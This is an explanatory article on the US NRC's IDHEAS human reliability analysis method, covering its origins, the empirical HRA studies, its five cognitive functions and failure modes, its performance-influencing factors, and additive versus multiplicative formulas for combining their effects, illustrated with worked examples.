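# IDHEAS: the US nuclear regulator's cognitive method for human error, its cross-domain database, and its use as a model for sorting AI failures

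## Human reliability analysis and why the NRC built a new method

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is used, mainly in the nuclear industry, to estimate how likely people are to fail at actions on which a system's safety depends. When equipment breaks in a power plant, the operators often have to notice the fault, work out what it means and respond within a fixed time, so any estimate of the plant's safety must include how often they would fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, developed a family of methods called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) to produce these estimates. IDHEAS describes any task in terms of five cognitive functions, and the NRC has used this shared description to pool error rates from nuclear plants, aviation, medicine and other fields in one database. Because the description does not depend on the job, it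 is also a possible model for sorting the failures of AI systems, for which much of the evidence is scores on particular benchmark tasks.

### Human error inside an accident sequence

HRA provides one input to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures into the probability of an accident. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, lists the systems and people that could keep it from damaging the reactor core, and calculates the probability that all of them fail. The failure of one human action in such a model is a human failure event (HFE). The probability that the action fails in its context is the human error probability (HEP).

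Take a reactor that loses the water supply to its steam generators, the boilers that carry heat away from the core. If the backup pumps fail as well, the steam generators boil dry. The operators can still "bleed and feed": they open relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit and pump fresh water into it. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the main supply fails once in 100 years, that the backup pumps fail in one such case in 1,000, and that the operators fail to start bleed and feed in time in two cases in 100. The frequency of core damage by this route is then

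0.01 per year × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per year,

or once in five million years. With an HEP of 0.2 instead of 0.02 it becomes once in 500,000 years, although every pump and valve is as reliable as before. Any mistake in the HEP passes straight through to the accident frequency.

### How the older methods worked

The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* counts about 50 HRA methods worldwide. One of the best known, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), is essentially a handbook of tables. An analyst breaks an action into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up the probability of skipping each step or doing it incorrectly, adjusts for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

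SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is quicker and has no long table of tasks. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory developed its first version in 1994 and gave it its present name in 1999, according to the NRC's *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005). The analyst starts from a nominal error rate, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by a number for each circumstance that makes error more or less likely. For example, a highly complex situation multiplies the diagnosis rate by 5, from 0.01 to 0.05. Other methods estimate the chance of a failed diagnosis from a curve based on the time available, a decision tree, or the judgment of a panel of experts.

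Such methods can be easy to check. A reader who has the multipliers can retrace a SPAR-H calculation in a minute. Their weakness was that few based their numbers on much data. The NRC said this was because relevant error records were scarce and those that existed often did not match the categories the methods used.

### One model, or guidance on many

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely in all its regulatory work, which made the human part of the calculation more important. The agency published a guide to good HRA practice in 2005 and evaluated existing methods against it in September 2006. Around this time its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, became uneasy about how many methods were in use. George Apostolakis, a member, told one meeting that the agency had three models "that we know of", according to the NRC transcript. Members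 recalled at a later meeting that the committee had recommended a comparison and the Commission had agreed, according to a transcript from the NRC (2008).

In one sentence of memorandum M061020, dated November 8, 2006, the Commission told the committee to evaluate the competing methods with the staff and outside parties, and then to recommend either one model for the whole agency or advice on choosing among several (Vietti-Cook, 2006, *Staff Requirements*). Two more directions followed, one on HRA data and one on methods for specific applications. One aim of all three was to reduce how much results varied between analysts and between methods (Chang, 2024, *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*).

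Nobody had measured well how large those differences were, so the NRC staff and partners abroad compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real operating crews. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, describes the first trial. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, while thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The staff who analyzed the crews' performance did not see the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

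Each accident came in an easy and a hard version. One was the loss of feedwater described above, for which the researchers could analyze ten crews. In the easy version, all ten started bleed and feed before the steam generators boiled dry. In the hard version, the water-level readings on two of the three steam generators were faulty, and seven of the ten crews missed that deadline, though all seven acted before core damage. The other accident was a burst tube inside a steam generator. In the easy version, one of 14 crews took too long to identify and isolate the damaged generator. In the hard version, where a broken steam line and missing radiation readings obscured the cause, seven of 14 did. Because the required action was the same in both versions, an HEP that ignored the circumstances would have been badly wrong for one version or the other.

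For the burst-tube events, the analysts' estimates of a single HEP differed by up to a factor of 100, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest. In the invented example above, that is the difference between an accident every 500,000 years and one every 50 million. For the feedwater events, the estimates differed by about a factor of ten or slightly more. Many teams underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest events, often because they assumed that crews with good written procedures would have little left to diagnose. No method was consistently high or low, which undercuts a common regulatory practice of treating some methods as safely pessimistic and using them for a first screening.

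Ten or 14 crews cannot confirm a small probability, however. For the feedwater runs, the researchers used a standard Bayesian estimate, in which *k* failures in *n* runs give a mean HEP of (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). No failures in ten runs gives 0.5/11, or about 0.05, with a 90 percent range from 0.0002 to 0.17. Predictions could differ by a factor of hundreds and still fit inside that range. Seven failures in ten runs give a mean of 0.68 and a range only a factor of two wide. The evidence that analysts were too optimistic about hard events is therefore much stronger than any evidence about the accuracy of their estimates for easy ones. The researchers gave more weight to whether a team had ranked the events correctly and foreseen the right difficulties.

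The Norwegian trial also left open whether the methods or the people using them caused the disagreement, because two teams had used the same method in only one case. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) tested this with nine teams of analysts, four methods and four crews at an American plant's training simulator. At least two teams used each method, and this time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. For most events, their estimates still differed by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The estimates differed most, by about three orders of magnitude, for the easiest event, a routine tube rupture that all three crews who attempted it handled in time.

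Some of the differences between estimates came from small choices by the analysts. Both SPAR-H teams saw that a misleading flow reading could confuse the crew, but one team counted it as complexity, for which the largest multiplier is 5, and the other as a fault of the human-machine interface, for which the largest is 50. Forester and colleagues thought both choices reasonable. With the largest multipliers, a nominal diagnosis error rate of 0.01 becomes either 0.05 or 0.5. For the routine tube rupture, one team broke the operators' work into 14 steps to quantify and another into two. For the hardest event, which all four crews failed, the choice between a seven-minute and a nine-minute time estimate made the difference between an HEP of 0.01 and an HEP of 1.

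Even when teams using the same method reached similar totals, they sometimes did so for different reasons, with one attributing the error to diagnosis and the other to execution. A plant acting on the analysis would have improved its displays in the first case and its controls in the second.

The spread of estimates was smaller than in Norway, and most teams' estimates rose with the difficulty of the events. Forester and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from the plant visits, from familiarity with American crews, or from what the analysts had learned in the earlier study. In both trials the weakest part was the qualitative analysis, in which analysts had to find out what would make a task hard for the people doing it and reflect that in their estimates.

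According to NRC conference slides (2021), the staff chose the first of the Commission's two options, a single model. They meant to combine the strengths of existing methods and improve on them with a firmer basis in cognitive science, less variation between analysts, better use of data, and a wider range of application.

The last of these became more pressing after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The NRC then required American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and the industry responded with portable pumps and generators under a program called FLEX. Most HRA methods dealt with crews in a control room following written procedures after a fault inside a running plant. They were of little help in estimating the chance that a crew would fail to haul a generator across a damaged site and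 connect it. The accident enlarged the project but did not start it, since the Commission's memorandum came more than four years earlier. The NRC wants the new method to cover FLEX equipment and external events, among other uses.

### The IDHEAS documents and the shape of an analysis

IDHEAS is spread over several publications, most of them in the NRC's NUREG series of technical reports:

- NUREG-2114 (January 2016), by Whaley, Xing and colleagues (2016), *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, is a review of research on human cognition and the foundation for the rest.
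- NUREG-2199, Volume 1 (March 2017), which the NRC produced with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, is a method for faults that arise inside a plant while the reactor is at power.
- NUREG-2198 (May 2021), by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), is the general methodology, IDHEAS-G, from which the NRC derives methods for particular uses.
- NUREG-2256 (October 2022), by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, is the working method for calculating HEPs. A first version came out in February 2020.
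- RIL 2025-01 (January 2025), one of the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2025), is IDHEAS-DATA, the database of human error rates.
- RIL 2025-02 (July 2025), from the same series, is a handbook of human error together with a verification of the database.

The at-power method was published in 2017, before the general methodology, but drew on a draft of it. The experience of building the at-power method then informed the 2021 version of the general methodology. Chang expects IDHEAS-ECA to be the agency's main tool for HEPs, including when the agency judges how serious a safety problem at a plant was.

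In an IDHEAS analysis, the analyst first describes the scenario, meaning the course of the event and the conditions people face in it, and identifies the human actions that matter to safety. Each action contains one or more critical tasks, parts whose failure makes the whole action fail. In an example from the general methodology, a crew has to notice the procedure's instruction to deploy a FLEX generator, transport it, connect it, and run it to power the plant's emergency circuits. For each critical task, the analyst then chooses the cognitive failure modes (CFMs) that apply, which are the ways the mental work behind the task can go wrong. A crew member might overlook the instruction (a failure of detection) or connect a cable wrongly (a failure of action execution). The most detailed level consists of the performance-influencing factors (PIFs), 20 kinds of circumstance, such as poor visibility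 or mental fatigue, that make those failures more likely.

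## Five cognitive functions and the ways they fail

The two SPAR-H teams in the American trial put the same misleading flow reading under different headings, and SPAR-H had no account of the operator's thinking to help them choose between the headings. The NRC considers this a common weakness of older methods, because analysts without a model of the mental processes behind an error can interpret the same behavior differently. IDHEAS therefore starts from a model of how people carry out a task and derives the possible failures from it.

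### From the psychology literature to causal trees

Whaley and colleagues laid the groundwork in NUREG-2114, for which they reviewed thousands of scientific papers and technical reports, including laboratory experiments, simulator runs with operating crews, and field studies in industries such as aviation and oil production. They wanted findings that would apply in the control room of a running reactor, so they favored research on trained experts who work in crews and follow procedures over research on novices.

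The team organized its findings around "macrocognition", which means thinking as it occurs in real work. Diagnosing a leak is an example, and it relies on smaller processes such as keeping a pressure reading in mind for ten seconds. Whaley and colleagues settled on five macrocognitive functions: detecting and noticing, understanding and sensemaking, decisionmaking, action, and teamwork.

For each function they collected the cognitive mechanisms it relies on, such as attention and working memory. They then asked what happens when each mechanism fails and grouped the outcomes into types of failure, which they called proximate causes. Finally, they searched known performance-influencing factors for those that could disturb each mechanism. This produced one causal tree per function, running from factor to mechanism to proximate cause to failed function.

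Whaley, Hendrickson and colleagues (2012), in *Bridging Human Reliability Analysis and Psychology, Part 2*, used one branch to explain how a poor safety culture can lead to bad decisions. People in such a plant may choose the wrong goal, such as continuing to operate with degraded equipment. This mechanism falls under the proximate cause "incorrect goals or priorities set", which makes decisionmaking fail. Existing HRA methods paid little attention to safety culture, but an analyst with no background in it could find the connection by following the branch.

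Some parts of the trees have better support than others. The mechanisms come from published findings. The proximate causes are only a way of sorting the mechanisms, and Whaley and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways. Many of the links between mechanisms and factors did not appear in the literature, so the team inferred them, labeled them expert judgment, and asked for later research to check them. The trees contain no probabilities or weights, so an analyst can use one to find possible causes of an error but not to learn how much each cause matters.

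### What the general methodology changed

For IDHEAS-G, the NRC staff extended the review to severe conditions, simultaneous events, and work spread over several teams and places. They also replaced proximate causes, which are ways of failing, with processors, the basic steps by which a function succeeds. An analyst can now describe how a task should go before asking how it could fail. The NRC treats the two terms as equivalent, but the lists differ. For decisionmaking, Whaley, Hendrickson and colleagues had three proximate causes, and IDHEAS-G has six processors.

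Teamwork changed the most. In NUREG-2114, it covered how crew members work together, which in a control room mainly meant communication and leadership. IDHEAS-G moves all of that into the other four functions. For example, one operator checking another's reading is part of detection. The fifth function, now called interteam coordination, covers only interactions between separate teams, such as the control room crew and operators out in the plant.

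Chang and Xing described an earlier version of IDHEAS-G with four functions. *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) returned to five, and the NRC kept the same five in IDHEAS-ECA, the working method.

### The functions and their processors

The table gives the 28 processors in plain words.

| Function | Processors | Example |
|---|---|---|
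| Detection | D1 know what to look for; D2 find the source and attend to it; D3 perceive and recognize the information; D4 check and correct it; D5 remember, record or report it | Reading a water level |
| Understanding | U1 select data; U2 choose or build a mental model of the situation; U3 fit the data to the model; U4 test and revise the explanation; U5 pass it on | Working out that a tube has burst |
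| Decisionmaking | DM1 settle who decides and how; DM2 set goals and criteria; DM3 gather data for the decision; DM4 choose or plan; DM5 think through the effects; DM6 communicate the decision and get it authorized | Choosing between two ways to cool the reactor |
| Action execution | E1 review the plan; E2 write or adapt the detailed steps; E3 coordinate the people involved; E4 carry out the steps; E5 check the effect and adjust | Opening a valve |
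| Interteam coordination | T1 set up roles and authority; T2 manage information; T3 keep a shared picture of events; T4 allocate people and equipment; T5 plan the joint work; T6 put decisions and commands into effect; T7 check and correct the work | Directing a field team by radio |

Detection begins before any signal arrives. An operator watching a tank has to know which gauge shows the level and what reading would mean trouble (D1) before she can look at the right gauge and read it. The NRC holds that this is true even of alarms, because experienced operators' expectations about alarms guide what they notice.

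In understanding, a person combines such readings with what they know about the system. No single instrument shows that a steam generator tube has burst. The generator's water level may look normal, since the automatic controls hold it steady while the plant is at power. The operator has to infer the leak from other signs, such as radiation in the steam line or a mismatch between the water going in and the steam coming out, and revise the explanation until it fits the readings.

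Decisions range from whether to carry out a prescribed action to what a whole emergency plan should contain. The six processors come largely from research on "naturalistic decisionmaking", which examines how experienced people such as firefighters and pilots choose under time pressure. These people tend to take one familiar solution at a time, imagine carrying it out, and then adopt, adjust or drop it. The NRC argues that this research also applies to control room crews who follow written procedures, because they still have to judge which procedure applies and whether it suits the situation.

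Few tasks need every processor. Someone who decides alone can skip DM1. A simple routine action may need only E4, whereas moving and connecting a portable generator in a storm would need most of the action processors. Much of action execution is mental, since it includes reading instructions and judging when to stop.

### From an overloaded memory to a failed task

The NRC illustrates the causal chain with an operator who has to track changes in several plant parameters at once. The number of parameters is a task attribute, a specific form of one of the 20 performance-influencing factors. It strains the mechanism of working memory, which the NRC says holds roughly 7 to 11 items. Beyond that limit, the operator begins to lose track of some parameters and misses changes in them. This error in perceiving and recognizing information (D3) makes detection fail, and the task fails because it depended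 on detection.

Other conditions can raise or lower the chance of error. Operators have less to remember when a display shows each parameter as a trend line, and more when the readings are spread across several panels. A tired operator can hold fewer items in memory. Exceeding a limit makes an error more likely but not certain, and sometimes several mechanisms have to fail before an error occurs.

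The NRC classifies errors by function and processor, and uses the mechanisms to explain them. It does not use the mechanisms as failure modes because they overlap too much. Attention and vigilance, for example, are hard to tell apart, so an analyst who counted failures of each would often count the same lapse twice.

### Three levels of failure mode

The NRC wants failure modes to be complete, separate from one another, specific enough to reflect circumstances, and visible in behavior. No single list meets all four criteria well, so IDHEAS-G has three, each more detailed than the last.

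The top level has five failure modes, one for each function. Together they cover any cognitive failure, but they are coarse. Misreading a gauge and forgetting to report a correct reading are both failures of detection, although they have different causes and may have different probabilities. The middle level therefore has one mode per processor, which separates the misreading (D3) from the missing report (D5). Most processors are mental events that observers cannot count, so for the third level the staff described about 60 modes in terms of behavior, such as attending to the wrong source of information (D2-2) or skipping steps of a procedure (E4-1). Interteam coordination has no third level because its seven middle-level modes are already observable and there is too little research to divide them further.

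Because each detailed mode belongs to one processor and each processor to one function, records with very different levels of detail can go into the same structure. Suppose one study reports only that pilots missed 3 percent of warnings, while a simulator log records exactly which gauge an operator looked at by mistake. An analyst can code the first as a failure of detection and the second as D2-2, and still use both to study detection in general. However, nobody can later divide the pilots' 3 percent among processors. The NRC expects users to adapt the detailed list. Someone studying manual work, for example, might use the detailed modes for action execution and the top-level modes for everything else.

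### A tripped pump, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a cooling pump trips (shuts off automatically) and the crew must start a standby pump by hand. Under the NRC's definitions, the steps fall roughly into the following functions.

| Step | Processors | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| An operator notices the alarm and sees which pump has stopped | D1–D3 | Does not perceive the alarm (D3-2) |
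| She confirms it on the flow gauge and tells the supervisor | D4, D5 | Does not pass the information on (D5-2) |
| The crew works out why the pump stopped | U1–U5 | Makes the wrong diagnosis (U3-2) |
| The supervisor decides to start the standby pump | DM2–DM6 | Chooses an unsuitable option (DM4-2) |
| An operator starts it and checks that flow recovers | E1, E4, E5 | Fails at a simple action (E4-2) |
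| The control room sends a field operator to inspect the stopped pump | T3, T5, T6 | The two teams have different pictures of the situation (T3) |

The calculation would not include every row. If the aim is to restore cooling, the inspection is not a critical task, and neither is the diagnosis if the procedure calls for the standby pump whatever the cause. The analyst also has to decide how many critical tasks the remaining steps make up. The NRC advises starting with as few as possible, splitting a task only where conditions differ between its parts, and stopping at the level for which data or expert knowledge exist. This advice would help with disagreements like those in the American trial over how finely to divide the work, but the NRC says there is no universal rule, so analysts would still need to use judgment.

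### The 14 crew failure modes of the at-power method

NUREG-2199, the earlier method for faults in a running plant, has no such hierarchy. Its analysts choose from one list of 14 "crew failure modes", also abbreviated CFM, like the cognitive failure modes of IDHEAS-G. These are errors by a control room crew, such as not attending to a key alarm, dismissing critical data, stopping data collection too early, misinterpreting a procedure, choosing an inappropriate strategy, or delaying a response.

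These six have close counterparts among the detailed modes of IDHEAS-G (D3-2, U1-1, U4-1, DM4-1, DM4-2 and E1-4). The main difference is that an analyst using IDHEAS-G also has to decide which cognitive function failed. With the at-power list, the analyst can simply record that the crew stopped collecting data too early. IDHEAS-G also classifies that lapse as a failure of understanding, although one could argue that it is a failure of detection.

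The at-power method could use a short list of failure modes because it deals with licensed crews guided by alarms and procedures. The NRC wanted the IDHEAS-G modes to suit any application, including the work of a field team in a flood. The developers took the probabilities for the at-power modes from expert judgment, but pooling error rates from other fields required modes that did not depend on control room equipment.

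### Whether the boundaries hold

In 2012 the developers, Whaley and colleagues, called the boundaries between the five functions "blurry" and wrote that operators move back and forth among them, often using several at once. The NRC later described the five top-level failure modes as "theoretically" non-overlapping, reasoning that each function has its own defined scope. That argument rests on definitions, and it does not show that two analysts would apply them alike to the same event.

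One of the NRC's own examples raises doubts about when to use the interteam coordination function. In an emergency, a technical support center has a field operator check a symptom, diagnoses the problem, gets approval from managers elsewhere, and has the control room crew act. The accompanying text describes interteam coordination as necessary for these teams to work together, but the diagram labels every step with processors from the other four functions and none with the interteam coordination processors, T1 to T7. Asking headquarters for approval, for instance, is labeled DM6. An analyst who had read only the definitions could reasonably have chosen interteam coordination.

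John Stetkar, a risk consultant, found similar problems in the drafts. The NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* shows that he had chaired the safeguards subcommittee that reviewed the project. He sent the agency 70 pages of comments on the 2019 draft and 56 on the 2020 draft. He didn't ask for a formal reply, so most of the evidence that the agency responded is in the revised text.

Stetkar's main objection, in *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198* (2019), was to the treatment of teamwork. He called it "somewhat artificial" to confine the function to work between teams, when most of its processors apply just as well within one. The draft did list shared thinking within a team as a mechanism of detection and of understanding, but nothing comparable for decisionmaking or action. He also asked whether poor communication in the control room would count twice when an event involved several teams,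 once under detection and again under teamwork. IDHEAS combines the probabilities of separate failure modes as if they were independent, so a single weakness with a 0.01 probability of causing failure would count as about 0.02 (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) if entered under two functions.

The final version keeps the division that Stetkar objected to but states it more clearly. The NRC renamed the function, added an explanation that closely follows his wording, and gave decisionmaking a mechanism for team decisions. Action execution still has no mechanism for shared thinking within a team, though one of its processors (E3) covers coordination. The clarification should reduce double counting if analysts can tell where one team ends and another begins. One table in the final report still labels the function "Teamwork" and lists interaction within teams as part of it.

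Stetkar also asked whether a processor was the same as a proximate cause, since the two seemed somewhat different to him. The NRC added a footnote to clarify that they are the same, but the footnote does not explain why the lists differ.

Stetkar also pointed out that two failure modes in the 2019 draft, "Action is not initiated" (E1-1) and "Fail to initiate action" (E3-2), were the same. The NRC rewrote E3-2 to cover the coordination of actions that people must perform in sequence, again in words close to his. Similarly, he thought E3-3, a failure to check plant status before starting an action, belonged with coordination. The NRC reworded E3-3 too, but it still concerns starting an action, so some overlap remains.

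Stetkar had less success with alarms. The detailed list separates failing to perceive a key alarm from failing to perceive other cues, and he saw no reason for the distinction. The NRC kept it and added the words "other than alarms" to the second group. In *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198* (2020), Stetkar accepted that the staff evidently wanted the separation but still found no reason for it. The distinction may come from the at-power method, which has a separate mode for key alarms.

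The 2020 draft also dropped the mode for misusing information the crew had correctly selected (DM3-3). Stetkar asked which of the remaining modes would cover that error, and the final version restores DM3-3. He also objected strongly to a sentence telling readers they could skip the chapters on cognition if the science did not interest them. The final version calls those chapters essential for understanding the scientific basis.

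These exchanges improved the definitions, but they also show how much the detailed list depends on its authors' choices. One careful reader found a duplicate and a gap in a set that was meant to have neither. Stetkar himself thought the functions and their processors were well explained, and expected that other people might write somewhat different detailed lists.

The vocabulary can also be hard for people outside the field. When the NRC asked experts to judge error probabilities for FLEX equipment, it did not use the functions' names. A comment in the safeguards committee's review pointed this out, and the NRC staff replied that they had changed the language to make the work easier for the experts.

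The hierarchy lets analysts disagree about some details of a failure but still agree on which function failed. One may think that an operator misread a cue and another that he never saw it, but both would say that detection failed. Disagreements about which function failed are harder to resolve. An operator who overlooks a relevant reading may have failed to attend to it (D2) or failed to select it as evidence (U1), and no higher-level category includes both. Analysts who later used the method did have trouble choosing failure modes. In IDHEAS-ECA, which works with the five functions, disagreement about which function failed affects the probability.

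## How context is described and how its effects combine

The probability of a failure mode depends on the circumstances, as the Norwegian trial showed with easy and hard versions of its accidents. IDHEAS describes these circumstances with 20 performance-influencing factors (PIFs), then combines the effects of those that apply into one number.

### The 20 factors

The NRC staff started from the factors in existing HRA methods, merged them, and added others from research and accident records. For example, people make more errors when they do two tasks at once. Analysts had been recording this under stress or task complexity, so the staff made it a separate factor. Each factor has a list of attributes, which are specific ways it can make a task harder. The table gives one attribute for each factor.

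| Category | Factor | Example of an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and situation | Workplace accessibility and habitability | A door needs a key |
| | Workplace visibility | Smoke or glare |
| | Noise | Short bursts of speech nearby |
| | Cold, heat and humidity | A cold workplace |
| | Resistance to physical movement | Heavy gloves |
| System | Transparency of systems and controls | A system does not reset as intended |
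| | Human-system interface | An indicator looks like its neighbors |
| | Equipment and tools | A part is missing |
| Personnel | Staffing | A key person is called away |
| | Procedures, guidance and instructions | Several documents must be open at once |
| | Training | More than six months between sessions |
| | Team and organization factors | A decision needs approval from many levels |
| | Work processes | Nobody checks a colleague's work |
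| Task | Information availability and reliability | A gauge gives a misleading reading |
| | Scenario familiarity | The usual explanation is wrong this time |
| | Multitasking, interruptions and distractions | A long interruption |
| | Task complexity | Many items to hold in mind |
| | Mental fatigue | Lack of sleep |
| | Time pressure and stress | A sense of urgency |
| | Physical demands | Lifting heavy objects |

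SPAR-H counts available time as a factor. IDHEAS leaves it off the list and accounts for a real shortage of time with a separate probability, P_t. Its time pressure factor covers only the feeling of urgency, which people can have even with plenty of time left, for instance because their training rewarded quick answers.

The NRC wanted factors that do not overlap or change one another, but acknowledged that this is difficult. An analyst could easily count one circumstance twice. A shortage of staff appears under both staffing and team factors, and heavy clothing appears under both resistance to movement and physical demands. The NRC also says that when an organization puts cost ahead of safety, it harms performance mainly through other factors, such as reduced staffing or training.

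### Attributes instead of ratings

In many older methods, the analyst rates each factor on a short scale, such as good, nominal or poor. The NRC objects that most effects vary continuously, so "poor" can mean anything from a slight effect to the worst possible one. For example, error rates rise steadily with the length of an interruption, but a rating of "poor" does not distinguish a three-second interruption from a 30-second one.

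Ratings also do not carry over from one study to another. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report on the database, point out that the "high complexity" of one source can be the "low complexity" of another. They therefore record the attribute and, where possible, the quantity that the researchers varied. For example, one can count the items that a person has to remember, whether that person is a driver or a reactor operator.

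Attributes also give analysts less room to disagree. IDHEAS has one for misleading information, which is a more obvious place for the flow reading that the two SPAR-H teams disagreed about in the American trial. Analysts can check some attributes against records, such as the number of months since a training session, but others are still matters of opinion, such as "inadequate" team cohesion and "bad" shift handovers.

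Every factor in IDHEAS has a base state, in which it has no observable effect on errors. Good conditions can return a factor to this state but cannot lower the error probability any further, whereas SPAR-H lowers it for unusually good conditions. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues asked eight developers and researchers of HRA methods about the benefits of good conditions. The NRC had commissioned this review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how IDHEAS calculates the effects of its factors. Most of those interviewed thought that good conditions help but that the benefit is hard to measure without an agreed baseline. A developer of Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a method for nuclear plants, had tried for a couple of years to include such benefits and found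 no consistent effect. The developer called the benefit the "John Wayne effect", because a risk assessment cannot assume that John Wayne will be on shift that day.

### Three factors set the base rate

In most older methods, the starting error rate depends on the type of task. SPAR-H has two types, and the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from which NARA derives, has nine. IDHEAS instead starts from three of its factors: information availability and reliability, scenario familiarity, and task complexity. Each attribute of these factors has its own error probability, and IDHEAS combines these probabilities as separate ways to fail. If none of the attributes applies, the base HEP is the lowest error rate for the failure mode in question.

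The other 17 factors have weights. A weight is the error rate with an attribute present divided by the rate without it. A weight of 2 doubles the base HEP, so it adds 0.01 to a base of 0.01 and 0.1 to a base of 0.1, whereas a base factor with a probability of 0.1 adds roughly 0.1 in either case.

The NRC regards the three base factors as major causes of error. According to Baweja and colleagues, it bases this on signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. Their review found little else to support the division between base factors and the rest. No other method they examined treats some factors as probabilities and the rest as multipliers, and none of their interviewees thought any factor needed different mathematics. HEART offers some indirect support, because its largest multiplier is for unfamiliarity and problems with information also rank high.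 But a shortage of time ranks high too, and HEART applies all its factors in the same way. Baweja and colleagues concluded that their results neither supported the division nor ruled it out.

### Adding and multiplying

Most older methods multiply the effects of the factors:

P = P_nominal × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Here P_nominal is the starting error rate and each *m* is the multiplier for one factor. IDHEAS adds the effects of its 17 weighted factors and applies the total to the base HEP:

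P = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)]

Only the part of each weight above 1 counts, because a weight of 1 means no effect. The full formula has other terms, including an interaction factor, C, which multiplies the result. The NRC sets C to 1 unless data suggest another value.

The two rules give similar results when the effects are small. Two weights of 1.2 raise the probability by a factor of 1.4 under adding and 1.44 under multiplying. Three weights of 5 raise it by a factor of 13 under adding and 125 under multiplying. With a base probability of 0.01, adding then gives 0.13, while multiplying gives 1.25, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Adding also reduces the error from counting a circumstance twice. If an analyst enters a weight of 5 for the same circumstance under two factors, the combined weight is 9 under adding and 25 under multiplying.

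The practice of multiplying goes back to THERP, the handbook of tables. SPAR-H, HEART, NARA and the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) also multiply. Baweja and colleagues describe the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM) as an exception. In SLIM, experts rate each factor, multiply the rating by the factor's importance, and add up the results. However, SLIM then converts this total, the success likelihood index (SLI), into a probability with the formula log HEP = *a* × SLI + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers themselves, so the factors in SLIM also have a multiplicative effect on the HEP.

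### What two experiments show

The NRC staff based their choice of addition on experiments that varied two or more factors separately and together. Xing and colleagues report that adding the effects fitted the results better than multiplying them in a limited set of studies. They also say that the wider literature follows neither rule and that the interaction can vary greatly between combinations of factors. In the general methodology, the NRC calls addition a rough estimate from an initial look at a small sample and asks for a much larger analysis.

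One experiment in the draft report, by Patten and colleagues, measured the error rates of drivers:

| | Experienced drivers | Inexperienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| High complexity | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The baseline is the error rate of experienced drivers on the simpler task, 0.12. Relative to that baseline, inexperience has a weight of 0.21/0.12, or 1.75, and complexity has a weight of 0.25/0.12, or 2.08. Adding the two effects predicts a combined weight of 1 + 0.75 + 1.08 = 2.83, while multiplying the weights predicts 1.75 × 2.08 = 3.65. The observed combined weight is 0.32/0.12, or 2.67. As error rates, the predictions are 0.34 for adding and 0.44 for multiplying, and the observed rate is 0.32.

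The driver data support adding effects in general, but IDHEAS would multiply these two, because complexity is one of its three base factors and experience belongs to training, one of the 17 weighted factors. The data count against this treatment of the pair, since an analyst who took 0.25 as the base HEP for the complex task and applied the weight of 1.75 for inexperience would get 0.44, the same overestimate as under the older rule.

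In another experiment, pilots read aircraft dials at five levels of brightness while undergoing an acceleration of 2 or 4 times normal gravity. At the brightest level, they misread 7 percent of the dials at either acceleration. At 0.15 candelas per square meter, the higher acceleration raised the error rate from 20 to 45 percent. Both rules wrongly predict that it would make no difference in dimmer light, because its weight measured at the brightest level is 1.

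The result changes with a different baseline. At 15 candelas per square meter, the error rate at 2 g was also 7 percent, but at 4 g it was 15 percent, which gives acceleration a weight of 2.14. The last two columns of the table show the errors at 4 g predicted from that weight.

| Brightness (candelas per square meter) | Errors at 2 g | Errors at 4 g | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying |
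|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7% | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| 15 (baseline) | 7% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 43% |
| 0.015 | 50% | 63% | 58% | 107% |

Multiplying now works well at 1.5 and 0.15 candelas but gives an impossible result in near darkness, where adding is closer. Since both baselines have the same error rate at 2 g, a researcher could not use the 2 g results to choose between them. A constant interaction factor would not solve the problem, because the higher acceleration left errors unchanged at the brightest level but multiplied them by 2.25 at 0.15 candelas and by 1.26 at the dimmest level.

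The last row also shows a limit of such experiments. When half of all readings are already wrong, added difficulty can at most double the error rate. Many HEPs in a risk assessment are far below 0.1, which leaves much more room for effects to multiply, so adding effects may not work as well for them as it does at high error rates.

### The views of the developers

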